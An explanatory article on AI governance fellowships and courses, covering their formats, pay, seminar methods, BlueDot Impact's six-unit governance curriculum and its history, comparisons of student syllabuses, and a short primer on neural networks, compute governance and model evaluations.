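# What AI governance fellowships teach: their seminar curricula and the skills they aim to build

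## What these fellowships are and how a seminar runs

AI governance is the work of deciding how governments, companies and international bodies handle advanced artificial intelligence, and AI governance fellowships train people to take part in it. The programmes vary so much that an employer can learn very little from seeing "fellow" on a CV. In the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* of AISST, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, students meet over dinner for two hours a week, for eight weeks, and have no homework. In Washington, TechCongress (2026), which places technologists on congressional staffs, offers its senior fellows $100,600 for a year of full-time work for a lawmaker or a committee.

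A few terms recur in nearly all the curricula. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though people disagree about how to recognise one. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) discussion thought that definitions based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or change military outcomes. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would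 be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it.

The curricula try to teach five things. The first is technical AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI is built, tested and secured to judge claims and proposals about it. The second is threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what means, and what could stop it. The third is how law-making and regulation work. The fourth is policy writing, especially the policy memo, a short document that gives a named decision-maker a problem, options and a recommendation. The fifth is work with stakeholders, the people and bodies with an interest in a decision or power over it. Programmes divide their time among the five very unevenly, and much of the difference comes from their format.

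### Four kinds of programme

A student fellowship is a weekly reading and discussion group that a university AI safety society runs, usually without pay. AISST has had more than 100 applicants in a round and accepted about half, including undergraduates and doctoral, law and business students. Columbia's counterpart, CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship*, has the same length and hours as AISST's, and its remote summer session is also open to working professionals and students at other universities.

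An open course is a short online course, held in small groups, that anyone may apply to. The main provider is BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022. Its governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours, over six weeks or in six consecutive days. BlueDot tells applicants that the course can help them explore a direction but, unlike the field's fellowships, does not include a full-time research placement.

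Placement fellowships train people and then put them to work in a government office or think tank. The Horizon Fellowship does this for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the 2027 fellows will train remotely and part-time from January to March, look for a host organisation in April and May, and generally start work in the summer. Fellows need no policy experience, but junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The host directs the work once the placement starts, so what a fellow learns depends heavily on the host. TechCongress, in its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, compares each congressional office to a small business with its own culture and procedures. It also warns applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed, and judges a fellow's success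 more by what they learn than by what they produce. Like Horizon, TechCongress covers more than AI, and its fellows may spend their time on encryption or health records.

Research fellows are paid to work on a supervised research project, usually for months. GovAI, a think tank that began at Yale in 2016 and now has offices in Washington and London, runs a fellowship each winter and summer. In GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the policy landscape before settling on a proposal with their supervisor. During the project they also attend question-and-answer sessions with experts, skills workshops and work-in-progress meetings. The project may result in a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. GovAI also has an "applied" track in London for people who do not want to do research, with projects proposed by GovAI or a partner such as the UK's AI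 Security Institute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, offers the same choice of tracks in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. All its fellows, up to 45 of them, spend the first two weeks together in Washington and can then stay there, move to London or work remotely.

| Type | Example | Length | Hours | Cost or pay | Intended participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
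| Student fellowship | AISST, spring 2026 | 8 weeks | 2 a week | Meals provided | Students, with or without policy experience |
| Open course | BlueDot Impact, governance course | 6 weeks or 6 days | 6–7 a week, or a day | Free | Engineers, policy and legal professionals, people weighing a career change |
| Placement fellowship | Horizon 2027, from Binghamton University | 6 months (junior) or 12 months, after training; second term possible | Full-time | Base salary of $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, by level | Technology specialists, from current students to senior managers |
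| Research fellowship | GovAI, Washington, winter 2027 | 3 months | Full-time | $21,000 stipend | Promising undergraduates to experienced professionals with the right to work in the US |

A fellowship's hours matter more than its name. A Harvard student who attends every meeting spends 16 hours on the subject, while a GovAI winter fellow, at 40 hours a week, spends about 480.

Some programmes fit none of the four types neatly. In September 2026 Johns Hopkins University held a full-time, three-week fellowship on AGI governance in Washington. Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, directed it with Seth Lazar and Nick Caputo. *Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy (SGP) AI Fellowship Program 2026* (Ogar, 2026) describes the planned schedule. Fellows would have lectures, seminars, group work and guest speakers five days a week, and finish with group projects such as model legislation or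 a new way of evaluating language models. The university covered travel, lodging and meals. It wanted people early in their careers who already had a decent grounding in frontier AI or its governance.

GovAI's U.S. AI Policy Program, which ran from September to December 2026, was structured like a student fellowship, but its participants were government staff and think-tank researchers with full-time jobs. Each week for 12 weeks, they read for three hours and met for two hours in the evening. The programme was free. It also tested participants, which is rare among the seminars. To list the programme on a résumé, they had to attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an oral exam on the material.

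### One week of a seminar

Seminars follow a fixed order of reading, writing and discussion. In BlueDot Impact's six-week version, for example, each week begins with four to five hours of reading and exercises. The readings for the first unit, *State of Play at the Frontier*, include a piece on "takeoff speeds" (how abruptly AI capabilities might accelerate) and an overview of theories of AI governance.

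In the written exercise, participants use the reading to develop a position that others can criticise. In one BlueDot Impact exercise, they spend one to two hours writing down an action for the next 30 days and a plan for the next six months. They put the text in a shared document and ask their discussion group to act as a "red team" by looking for the strongest argument against the plan. The group might argue, for example, that the chosen work is unimportant or that the participant is badly placed to do it.

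The facilitator, who leads the discussion but does not necessarily lecture, also prepares. Chris, a medical doctor who facilitates biosecurity groups, described the routine on BlueDot Impact's blog. Two days before the call, Chris sends a reminder and asks who is preparing which part of the exercise, so that participants do not all arrive with the same case. Chris also copies striking quotations and open questions from the reading into the group's shared document, and writes answers to the exercises in advance because Chris finds it much harder to challenge participants' answers without one to compare them with.

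The group of about eight then meets for a two-hour video call. Participants first read and comment on one another's notes. They then explain the part they prepared in smaller breakout rooms, while Chris, the facilitator, moves from room to room with the microphone off. Timers in the shared document keep the activities moving, but Chris lets a good discussion run on. When someone talks for more than a minute or two, Chris raises a virtual hand to signal that they have two more sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If they keep talking, Chris sums up their point and calls on someone else, with some preference for people who have not yet spoken. Before the call ends, the group divides up the following week's exercise.

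Facilitators do not have to design the activities themselves. BlueDot's *Template Session Plans* (2024), written for an earlier course on technical AI safety, told them to copy the activities into the group's document just before each session, because staff kept improving the plans during the course. Other organisers divide the time differently. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, a five-week series that takes its readings from BlueDot, begins each morning with a 20-minute briefing, followed by 40 minutes of discussion relating the readings to participants' own legislative problems and 30 minutes in small groups.

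### Discussion in place of lectures

The educational case for this arrangement is active learning, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Adding Active Learning* sums up as "Ask, don't tell". Students who work together on a task have to reason with the material, whereas in a lecture they may just memorise definitions. BlueDot Impact trains its facilitators in this approach, and the reading list in its *Facilitating Sessions* covers questioning techniques, active learning and the difference between an instructor and a facilitator. BlueDot told applicants that an earlier two-week version of the training covered facilitation skills rather than knowledge of AI safety.

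Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics, helped BlueDot design such training in 2023. They later taught a similar course to organisers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and from which many AI safety groups grew. In *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, they describe facilitation as a repeating cycle. The facilitator asks a question, pauses, picks a person, listens, elaborates on the answer and summarises, and keeps asking what the group's purpose is at that moment.

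The subject also suits discussion. AISST asks its students how far the United States should put "the free world prevailing" ahead of coordination with China on safety. No lecturer can settle that question, and anyone who will have to brief an official on it needs practice in defending a view against criticism.

Cost probably matters as well, since a lecture course needs an expert every week, while a discussion group needs only a reading list and a capable chair. BlueDot Impact (2026) lets any student society reuse its readings, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking, if the society credits BlueDot and runs the course under its own name. Programmes with money and contacts do bring in experts. Johns Hopkins planned faculty lectures, and GovAI gives its evening participants a guest to question every week. This suggests that student groups go without lecturers partly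 because they cannot get them.

### Where the format fails

Discussions go badly when participants haven't done the reading, and facilitators have not found an easy remedy. Chris used to let unprepared participants listen silently, but they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared again. Chris now asks them to move to another session and explain what kept them from preparing. Lens Academy, which runs small-group courses on AI risk, uses peer pressure and a recall exercise. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account, describes partners who check each week that the other has done the reading, and an exercise in which everyone writes down what they remember of a chapter before looking back at it. The participant found the partner system surprisingly effective, but this is one enthusiastic person's impression.

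Many student groups avoid uneven preparation by assigning no homework. AI Safety UCI, a student group whose eight-week programme covers the technical side of the field, has members read during meetings, which combine reading and discussion and last an hour and a half to two hours. Everyone then reads the same pages, but far fewer of them. The Harvard and Columbia fellowships take 16 hours in total, whereas a BlueDot participant spends 24 to 30 hours on preparation alone. A graduate of a student fellowship may therefore have covered each of the field's big questions only once, and briefly.

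The supply of facilitators is a harder limit. Northwestern University's AI Safety & Governance student group, announcing its *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, named three students who would lead the Thursday discussions and called experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck" on how many people it could accept. The organisers of the AI Safety, Ethics and Society course, a larger online programme, say its size depends on how many excellent facilitators they can recruit. Reusable materials only partly ease the shortage. BlueDot publishes its facilitator training for others to use, but it does not train other groups' facilitators, and for its own official local groups it accepts only people who have facilitated for it before or know the field deeply.

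Some student facilitators learn on the job. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, that used BlueDot's materials and drew about nine people a week. Its organiser did not feel ready at the start but was glad to have gone ahead. It is hard to say how much training would have helped. Saeri and Noetel found that the confidence of participants in their training course rose by half a point on a five-point scale, and rose least in asking questions, the first step of their cycle. But only nine people answered the survey before the course and seven after it, and greater confidence may not mean greater skill.

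Groups of mixed background cause a different problem. In Christchurch, people tended to stay with their friends, which made them less willing to voice opinions they were unsure of. The organiser regretted not making it normal to be wrong and not starting with a pizza evening. Some programmes group people by background beforehand. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, an early model for the format, put participants in groups of four to six based on what they already knew about machine learning and safety. AISST tries to match students of similar background when timetables allow.

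Sorting participants into similar groups makes conversation easier, but a group of only law students gets no practice talking with engineers, in a field where engineers and lawyers must explain their work to each other. GovAI deliberately picks people at different levels of seniority for its evening programme. Johns Hopkins wanted both researchers and practitioners, and planned to open with a session to fill the gaps in what each knew about AI and government.

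## One governance course, unit by unit

BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course is useful to examine in detail because so many other groups borrow from it. Its six units take about 40 hours in all. BlueDot Impact warns applicants that the course does not teach corporate compliance or rules for using AI at work. Most of the examples are American, with some from Britain, the EU and China.

The reading changes quickly. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, a local run of BlueDot's course in November and December 2026, follows the curriculum that BlueDot updated that September. Of the 30 core readings the group lists, half date from 2026 and only three from before 2025. Participants get a current picture, but much of it will be out of date within a year or two, so what they practise in the exercises probably matters more in the long run than what they read.

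### Unit 1: judging claims about AI

Participants start by reading the kind of documents that policy advisers have to interpret. One is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's published account of how it tested the model and what it found. Another is from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Participants also read an explainer on safety testing by Ji, Venkatram and Batalis, and an essay by Helen Toner on "jaggedness", the way a model can excel at one task and fail at another that looks no harder.

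These sources can support different conclusions. A developer chooses what to put in its system card, and an outside tester may see only part of the system. A high score on tidy, well-defined tasks may be weak evidence of performance on messy ones. BlueDot also assigns an analysis by Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk of a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

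For the exercise, participants write a short briefing for a decision-maker. A summary of seven documents wouldn't help an official decide whether to demand more tests from a developer, so participants have to pick the evidence relevant to that decision and say how far to trust it. In the discussion, they act as members of an imaginary oversight board with government backing. By May 2026, the unit also included BlueDot Impact's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a reading on how governments could follow through on companies' promises to prepare for dangerous AI.

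### Unit 2: finding out who can act

The imaginary board has powers that no real body has, and BlueDot Impact opens the next unit, *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, with that fact. Participants return to the Hugging Face incident and ask who, if anyone, had to be told about it and who could have acted. They start with an article by Arnold and Llerena, who looked for a law requiring someone to report the incident and concluded that it was unclear whether one existed.

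BlueDot then asks participants to distinguish, throughout the rest of the reading, between legal authority to act and the people, access and technical skill needed to do so. A regulator might have the right to demand a company's test results but employ nobody who can interpret them, while a government testing institute might have excellent engineers but no power to make a company give them access. BlueDot expects most institutions to have one without the other, and tells participants to look in these gaps for "windows", or openings where a new rule or body could become established.

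The readings cover several kinds of institution:

- For companies, participants read parts of METR's comparison of developers' safety policies, including the parts on the abilities that would trigger extra precautions and on the conditions for halting development.
- For the United States, they read Anton Leicht's forecast of when Congress might pass AI laws, up to 2027.
- For China, they read Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer on a framework that relies on technical standards and testing more than on statutes.
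- For Britain, they read a paper from CLTR, a London think tank, on what the government could do abroad through its AI Security Institute without a new law.

They also read the risk-management section of the *International AI Safety Report*. In the exercise, they map these actors and what each depends on. This is a practical skill, since even a good proposal will fail if it is addressed to a body that cannot carry it out. But the six core readings take only two hours and 50 minutes, an average of less than half an hour each, so participants will know which Chinese document to look up but not much about how Chinese regulation works.

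BlueDot also revises the unit's readings quickly. In March 2026 the core readings included an essay by Miles Brundage, who argued that governments had missed their chance in 2025 and could now only practise triage. By December that essay was optional and the article on the Hugging Face incident had become a core reading.

### Unit 3: comparing strategies

After learning who could act, participants compare views of what those bodies should do. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* begins with "Radical Optionality", a paper by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock that offers a strategy for people who do not know which future to expect. The student group at Harvard similarly asks how mandatory disclosures and more expertise in government could keep regulators' options open.

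Participants then read a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that sorts nine "strategic visions" for AI along two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed. A single state-run AI project would lie at one corner, and many competing companies under light rules at the opposite one. The report rates each vision on the risk that AI systems take over, the risk of war, the concentration of power, and feasibility. The ratings show the trade-offs between visions. Putting all advanced AI under one authority might make it easier to enforce precautions, but whoever ran that authority would have enormous power. Participants also read a section on which policies are worth pursuing under any of the visions. This may be the most useful part for someone working in government, because it helps people agree on a next step even if they disagree about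 the future.

A paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compares five American proposals by their assumptions about who would oversee AI, who would take part, and whether the mechanism would work. For those with more time, BlueDot suggests the policy section of "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It starts from a very different forecast but ends up close to Radical Optionality, and BlueDot asks participants to work out where the two really disagree.

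After this survey, participants look closely at two plans. BlueDot Impact's *Face off* has them assume that countries can coordinate on AI, and then choose between a moratorium on frontier development ("Plan S") and continued progress under verification and safety conditions ("Plan A"). For each plan they must:

1. trace the route from the intervention to a good outcome;
2. find the plan's hardest dependency and its most serious way of failing;
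3. compare the two on compliance, competent institutions, concentration of power, and the conditions for restarting or speeding up development;
4. say what both plans would need to have in place before a crisis.

One possible answer to the last item is a reliable way of checking who is training large models. Both plans depend on verification, because a country that can cheat undetected can break a moratorium as easily as it can ignore safety conditions.

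The AI 2040 team wrote both plans, and BlueDot tells participants that the team sympathises with a moratorium but recommends Plan A. BlueDot therefore adds a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a shutdown, so that participants read the case for one from a supporter. Participants may reject both plans, but they must then name a premise the plans share and explain what follows from rejecting it. This rule is fair, though someone who doubts that international coordination is possible has to start by assuming that it is.

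The optional readings also disagree with one another. Dean Ball proposes that governments certify private regulators to oversee AI developers. Gabriel Weil objects to letting developers pay the people who check them. He would require developers to buy liability insurance and leave the assessment to the insurers.

In the written exercise, BlueDot Impact's *Argue it out (with yourself)*, participants make the best case for a view they disagree with. This is good preparation for policy work, where advisers often have to anticipate an opponent's argument or explain it to a boss. It also tests whether participants understand the positions or just like some and dislike others.

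### Unit 4: testing the strategies against fast progress

Many governance proposals assume that institutions will have time to respond. In BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, participants ask whether those proposals would still work if AI greatly sped up research, including research on AI itself. They read William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on what this scenario might look like, and CSET on competing models of how far the automation of AI research could go. They also read OpenAI's account of using AI in its own research, which BlueDot considers the closest thing to evidence.

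BlueDot tells participants to be wary of that evidence and refers them to the methods appendix. More code and more experiments don't necessarily speed up progress in proportion, because people and computing power may still be bottlenecks. The choice of tasks can make the acceleration look larger than it is. Capabilities and safety research may also speed up by different amounts, and that difference would matter a great deal to a government.

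Three of the readings undermine the plans participants have just compared. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that states will race no matter what anyone proposes. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate AI on its own must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The unit's author thinks this already roughly describes the world, but also lists its problems: the red lines are unclear, states would struggle to observe one another's progress, and sabotage only delays a rival.

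Michael Nielsen questions whether controlling AI is the right goal. According to BlueDot, Nielsen's main worry is that a deep understanding of nature gives whoever has it power, including cheap ways to cause ruin. Regulators can restrict how companies deploy a model but cannot take back knowledge that has spread. If Nielsen is right, even a perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous, and most of the course's proposals address only part of the problem. Nielsen names some alternatives but admits to seeing no complete way to make them work.

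The third challenge comes from an abstract essay in which Richard Ngo argues that centralised agents are more efficient and distributed ones more robust. The unit's author applies this to governance, arguing that people who have read about races and sabotage may want strong central oversight, but that somebody could capture or abuse a strong central body. The author labels this application "mine, not his", which makes it easier for participants to disagree with it.

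The exercise takes about an hour. Participants pick a proposal and ask whether it would still work if AI advanced quickly. For instance, if a licensing agency needs 18 months to write a rule and developers release several generations of models in that time, each rule will be out of date by the time it is finished. Participants then have to decide whether to give the agency emergency powers, and what would stop it from misusing them.

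### Unit 5: taking a side, with three questions unfinished

Participants next choose one of two disputed questions, write down a position, and defend it before the group. The first question is how to handle open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as they become more capable. The second is when, if ever, to slow frontier development, and who should do it. The readings include Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", which argues against a pause, Joe Carlsmith's essay on restraining AI development, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own safety commitments.

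This was the least finished part of the course. On 1 May 2026 BlueDot Impact listed five questions for the unit and marked three of them "wip" (work in progress): how much direct control governments should have over AGI, what the prospects are for international governance, and how to handle the geopolitics of dangerous dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military or criminal uses. The same three were still marked "wip" on 6 June, in BlueDot Impact's *Contested Questions in AI Governance*, and on 27 August. AI Safety Montréal, which follows the September update, offers its group only the two finished questions.

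The gap is awkward because all three unfinished questions concern the powers of states or relations between them. Participants still encounter international agreements when they compare Plan A and Plan S, and the materials for this unit include the full text of MIRI's treaty. But they do not spend a whole unit on whether any treaty could succeed, and both plans depend on the answer.

### Unit 6: making a plan

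In the last unit participants turn from what the world should do to what they should do. BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* divides the writing into three parts, with about an hour for all of them:

| Part | Suggested time | What participants write |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20 minutes | Their picture of where AI is heading, and two or three uncertainties that would change their recommendations if resolved |
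| Needs | 15 minutes | Three to five things that ought to happen, whether anyone does them well now, and what stands in the way |
| Their own role | 25 minutes | Their skills, contacts, location, savings and free time, and where these give them an advantage |

Participants then name the one thing they would work on if they could do nothing else for six months, and say how they would spend a $1 million grant. They also imagine that an AI catastrophe has happened by 2030 and say what they would wish they had started today. They use these answers in the 30-day action and six-month plan that the group then criticises.

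BlueDot also asks participants which of the nine strategic visions they now find most plausible, and whether their answer has changed since they first read about them. Few other parts of the course require them to record whether the reading changed their minds. However, the exercise trains judgement about careers more than about policy. The completed plan may help the person who wrote it, but an employer would learn more from a good memo.

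### How the course changed

The course began in 2021 as a proposed governance track within AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online seminar mainly about technical safety. For participants who chose the track, its readings would have replaced those for weeks 5 to 7. By the end of the year it had become a separate programme. Its announcement, *AI Governance Course*, explained that no existing introduction could serve large numbers of people and also offer breadth, depth, accountability and careers information. The programme took 11 weeks, at two to four hours a week, and ended with a capstone project.

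Members of the organising team went on to found BlueDot. BlueDot Impact (2023) lengthened the course to 12 weeks at about five hours a week, including an hour of questions to an expert. It also renamed the series "AI Safety Fundamentals", without the "AGI". The content had a clear line of argument, which BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* sets out:

1. Advanced AI could cause catastrophes, through systems that act against human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism or worse conflicts between states.
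2. Standards and regulation could reduce the danger in countries that adopt them.
3. Other countries may not regulate, so a cautious group of states could try to stay ahead, using export controls on chips, better information security and immigration policy.
4. That group could then grow through treaties, if technology let members verify compliance without exposing secrets.

BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* covered other ideas, such as slowing AI down or building an international laboratory modelled on CERN, in a single week near the end, so participants learned one strategy thoroughly and the others only briefly. The last of its nine units was a four-week project. In 2026, participants compare nine visions and argue for one they reject. They probably come away less sure of what to do, but better able to follow a debate in which experts disagree.

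The 2023 course also asked for much less reading. A copy of its reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), gives a total of 11 hours and 35 minutes for the eight taught weeks. In late 2026 the core readings for just three units, on power, strategies and fast progress, took ten hours and 20 minutes. BlueDot itself wrote ten of the 2023 course's 40 core readings, including introductions to chips, safety standards and international cooperation. None of the 40 is among the core readings that BlueDot or AI Safety Montréal lists for 2026, by which time the field had produced enough literature for BlueDot to stop writing its own.

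The changes in between were smaller. By 2024 the course had more reading and longer discussions, and AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* put the cost at about £600 per participant. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track*, an early form of today's intensive format, packed the material into 15 hours over five days. BlueDot revised the curriculum again in April 2025, but its *Governance Course* (2025) still described the aims in terms of risks, regulation and foreign policy. One unit from the 2025 version, *The AI Policy Toolkit*, kept BlueDot's own historical case studies and a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, and added two papers on making society more resilient to AI.

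The larger change came after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. BlueDot Impact wrote that the model's results had surprised even experts, and that its own courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. Its staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, asking how soon dangerous systems might arrive, how fast bad actors would get them, whether AI would favour attack or defence, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The interviewees' strategies ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised training in a more resilient society.

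BlueDot responded by organising its teaching around "defence in depth", an approach used in nuclear reactors and aircraft, where engineers install several independent safeguards and expect some to fail. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI: prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous abilities, constrain what the models do, withstand the harm that gets through, and adapt society to AGI. BlueDot argued that governance matters to all five, so it made governance one of four tracks, each under a specialist it would hire, in a new set of courses. The courses were to start appearing in late 2025.

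Those reasons mainly explain why BlueDot rebuilt its whole range of courses, but they also explain some of the choices in this one. The 2023 course had opened with three weeks on machine learning, catastrophic risks and the difficulty of making AI safe. Once a separate AGI Strategy course introduced the subject, the governance course could leave most of that out. In mid-2026 BlueDot described the governance course as taking 25 hours and recommended AGI Strategy first. By November it took 40 hours and required no earlier course, though BlueDot said that some familiarity with AI's abilities and risks would help. Newcomers may therefore start without the preparation that the 2023 course provided in its first three weeks.

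The course no longer has a separate week on chips, and the standard paper on governing AI through computing power became optional. The course also dropped the four-week project. This may be the cut that hurts job seekers most, since BlueDot had encouraged participants in 2023 to use the time for a writing sample. Shorter weekly exercises replaced the project, giving participants more practice but less to show. The course added the close reading of system cards, the map of institutions, the exercise in arguing for the other side, and the unit on fast progress.

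### Five syllabuses compared

BlueDot's choices look more distinctive beside those of other programmes. Brown's student group, BAIST (2026), uses the same format as Harvard's AISST, with two-hour meetings and no homework. ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, created Deep Dive for people who have finished an introduction like these because many learners were lost afterwards, according to *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*. Deep Dive has eight main sessions, each with two to four hours of preparation, three optional sessions, and then three weeks for a capstone. Its designers considered adopting a curriculum by Legal Priorities, a legal research group, but it best suited American lawyers and they wanted a global course.

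The EU Tech Policy Fellowship was a placement fellowship for people starting careers in European policy. The 2023 edition combined a six-week remote study group with two week-long training camps in Brussels, according to Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023*. Training for Good's curriculum for the fellowship covers about 60 hours and gives 60% of that time to AI governance and policy. The programme has since become the Talos Fellowship, which includes eight weeks of training, a week in Brussels and a placement of four to six months, according to Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*.

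In the table, each session counts once, under the subject that takes up most of it. "Institutions and law" means bodies and rules that already exist, and "policy proposals" means what governments or companies could do next. AISST describes its spring 2026 programme as seven questions, and ENAIS advertised Deep Dive by topic, so their rows count questions and topics rather than sessions. The EU fellowship's row is in hours.

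| Programme | What the row counts | Technical background | Threat models | Institutions and law | Policy proposals | Skills and careers | Mixed or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, late 2026 | 6 units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AISST, Harvard, spring 2026 | 7 questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| BAIST, Brown, spring 2026 | 9 sessions | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| ENAIS, Deep Dive | 7 topics | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
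| TFG, EU Tech Policy Fellowship | About 60 hours | – | – | – | – | – | About 36 hours on AI governance and policy |

Several of these entries are debatable. BlueDot's unit on fast progress counts as threat models because most of its reading is about how acceleration could go wrong, but its exercise is about proposals. Brown's three "other" sessions are an opening session on foundations, a session on a topic chosen by a guest, and a survey of current safety work. The EU fellowship's 36 hours cover risks, geopolitics and the semiconductor market, so they don't fit under one heading. They also cover discriminatory algorithms and recommender systems, which don't get their own session in any of the other four.

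Even so, the programmes differ on what a beginner needs. Harvard's students spend most of their time on what governments should do, while Brown's spend three sessions on current government policy in the United States, in the EU and China, and in the Middle East and North Africa. Neither group has a session on skills or careers, whereas Deep Dive ends with a capstone and BlueDot has participants write or map something in every unit. A count by subject does not capture those exercises.

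The sessions also differ in length. Brown's three sessions on national and regional policy take six hours altogether, about as long as BlueDot's single unit on institutions. A course with a zero for a subject may still cover it. In an earlier Harvard syllabus, AISST (2025), the week on safety standards included a paper on American agencies' existing powers over frontier AI.

The five syllabuses are also not fully independent of one another. An earlier version of Harvard's opened with three of the readings from BlueDot's 2023 week on machine learning. BASIS, the group at Berkeley, says it adapted its curriculum from Harvard's. Brown's autumn 2025 programme (BAIST, 2025) had a session called "The AI Policy toolkit", like BlueDot's 2025 unit, and two whose titles match Harvard's word for word. A gap in one popular syllabus can therefore easily appear in several others.

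Brown's programme has since moved in the same direction as BlueDot's. In autumn 2025 it included sessions on machine learning and on the risks of advanced AI, and its stated focus was safety and "catastrophic risk prevention". By spring 2026 it no longer listed either session but did list one on the Middle East and North Africa, and its stated focus was safety, regulation and current geopolitics.

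## Teaching how AI works to people who will shape policy

Most beginners' courses, unlike Brown's latest, still start with the technology. At Berkeley, BASIS opens with a meeting on the difference between AI safety and AI security, then assigns four items that together take just under an hour. AISST used three of the same four at Harvard in summer 2025. ILINA, a programme in Nairobi, assumes less prior knowledge. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* devotes the first week to what a computer is and how coding works, and introduces machine learning in the second. All three courses use the same 2017 video on neural networks from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown.

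### From neural networks to chips

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. The network in the video takes the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit, multiplies these numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers until it guesses a digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are useless. During training, a program measures how wrong each guess was, nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. A language model learns in much the same way, except that it guesses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers call the weights and a few similar numbers the model's parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

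Nobody writes the rules a model follows, so an inspector can't find the line of code that produced a dangerous answer, and the developer can't fix the problem by deleting one. The developer has to train the model further or put filters around it, then test it again to see whether the change worked. Someone who understands this will see why AI regulation relies so heavily on testing.

Both student groups then assign Ben Buchanan's paper on the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), the three ingredients of machine learning. The division is useful because a government can influence each ingredient by different means. Privacy and copyright law affect data, but data is easy to copy, and Abungu has participants discuss whether anyone can govern it "in any consequential way". Algorithms are ideas, which spread through papers and people who change jobs, so visas and research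 funding may affect them more than bans do. Compute depends on chips, which officials can count and stop at a border.

MAIA, the student group at MIT, describes controlling compute as a promising way to govern AI because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. In Week 7 of its 2026 course, students learn three ways to do this. Governments can track chips to see who can train large models, steer chips towards some users rather than others, and enforce rules by cutting off the chip supply of anyone who breaks them.

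Scaling means improving models by giving them more parameters, data and compute. The gains have been regular enough for companies to plan around them. AISST assigns extracts from an article on whether chip manufacturing or a shortage of data will stop scaling before 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a rule that takes two years to write will apply to models trained with 25 times as much compute as those available when drafting began. This growth also requires electricity and buildings, and GovAI's evening programme for policy staff covers energy and data centres alongside chips.

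Export controls show how a technical detail can defeat a policy that nearly everyone supports. In October 2022, the United States first restricted exports of chips above a certain level of performance. According to *Technical governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, Nvidia had a new chip on the market for Chinese customers within months, with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to escape the rule. Companies could also use controlled chips remotely through cloud services, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that loophole.

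AISST asks its students how well the chip export controls have achieved their goals. To answer, students need to consider separately whether Chinese companies got fewer advanced chips and whether they built weaker models as a result, because a company short of chips might find ways to train good models with less compute.

### Evaluations and open weights

Nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so developers and governments run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Testers might check whether it can find a security flaw in software. Safety evaluations measure other things, such as whether the model refuses to help a user with an attack. A model that reliably refuses may still be capable of the attack, which matters if someone removes its safeguards.

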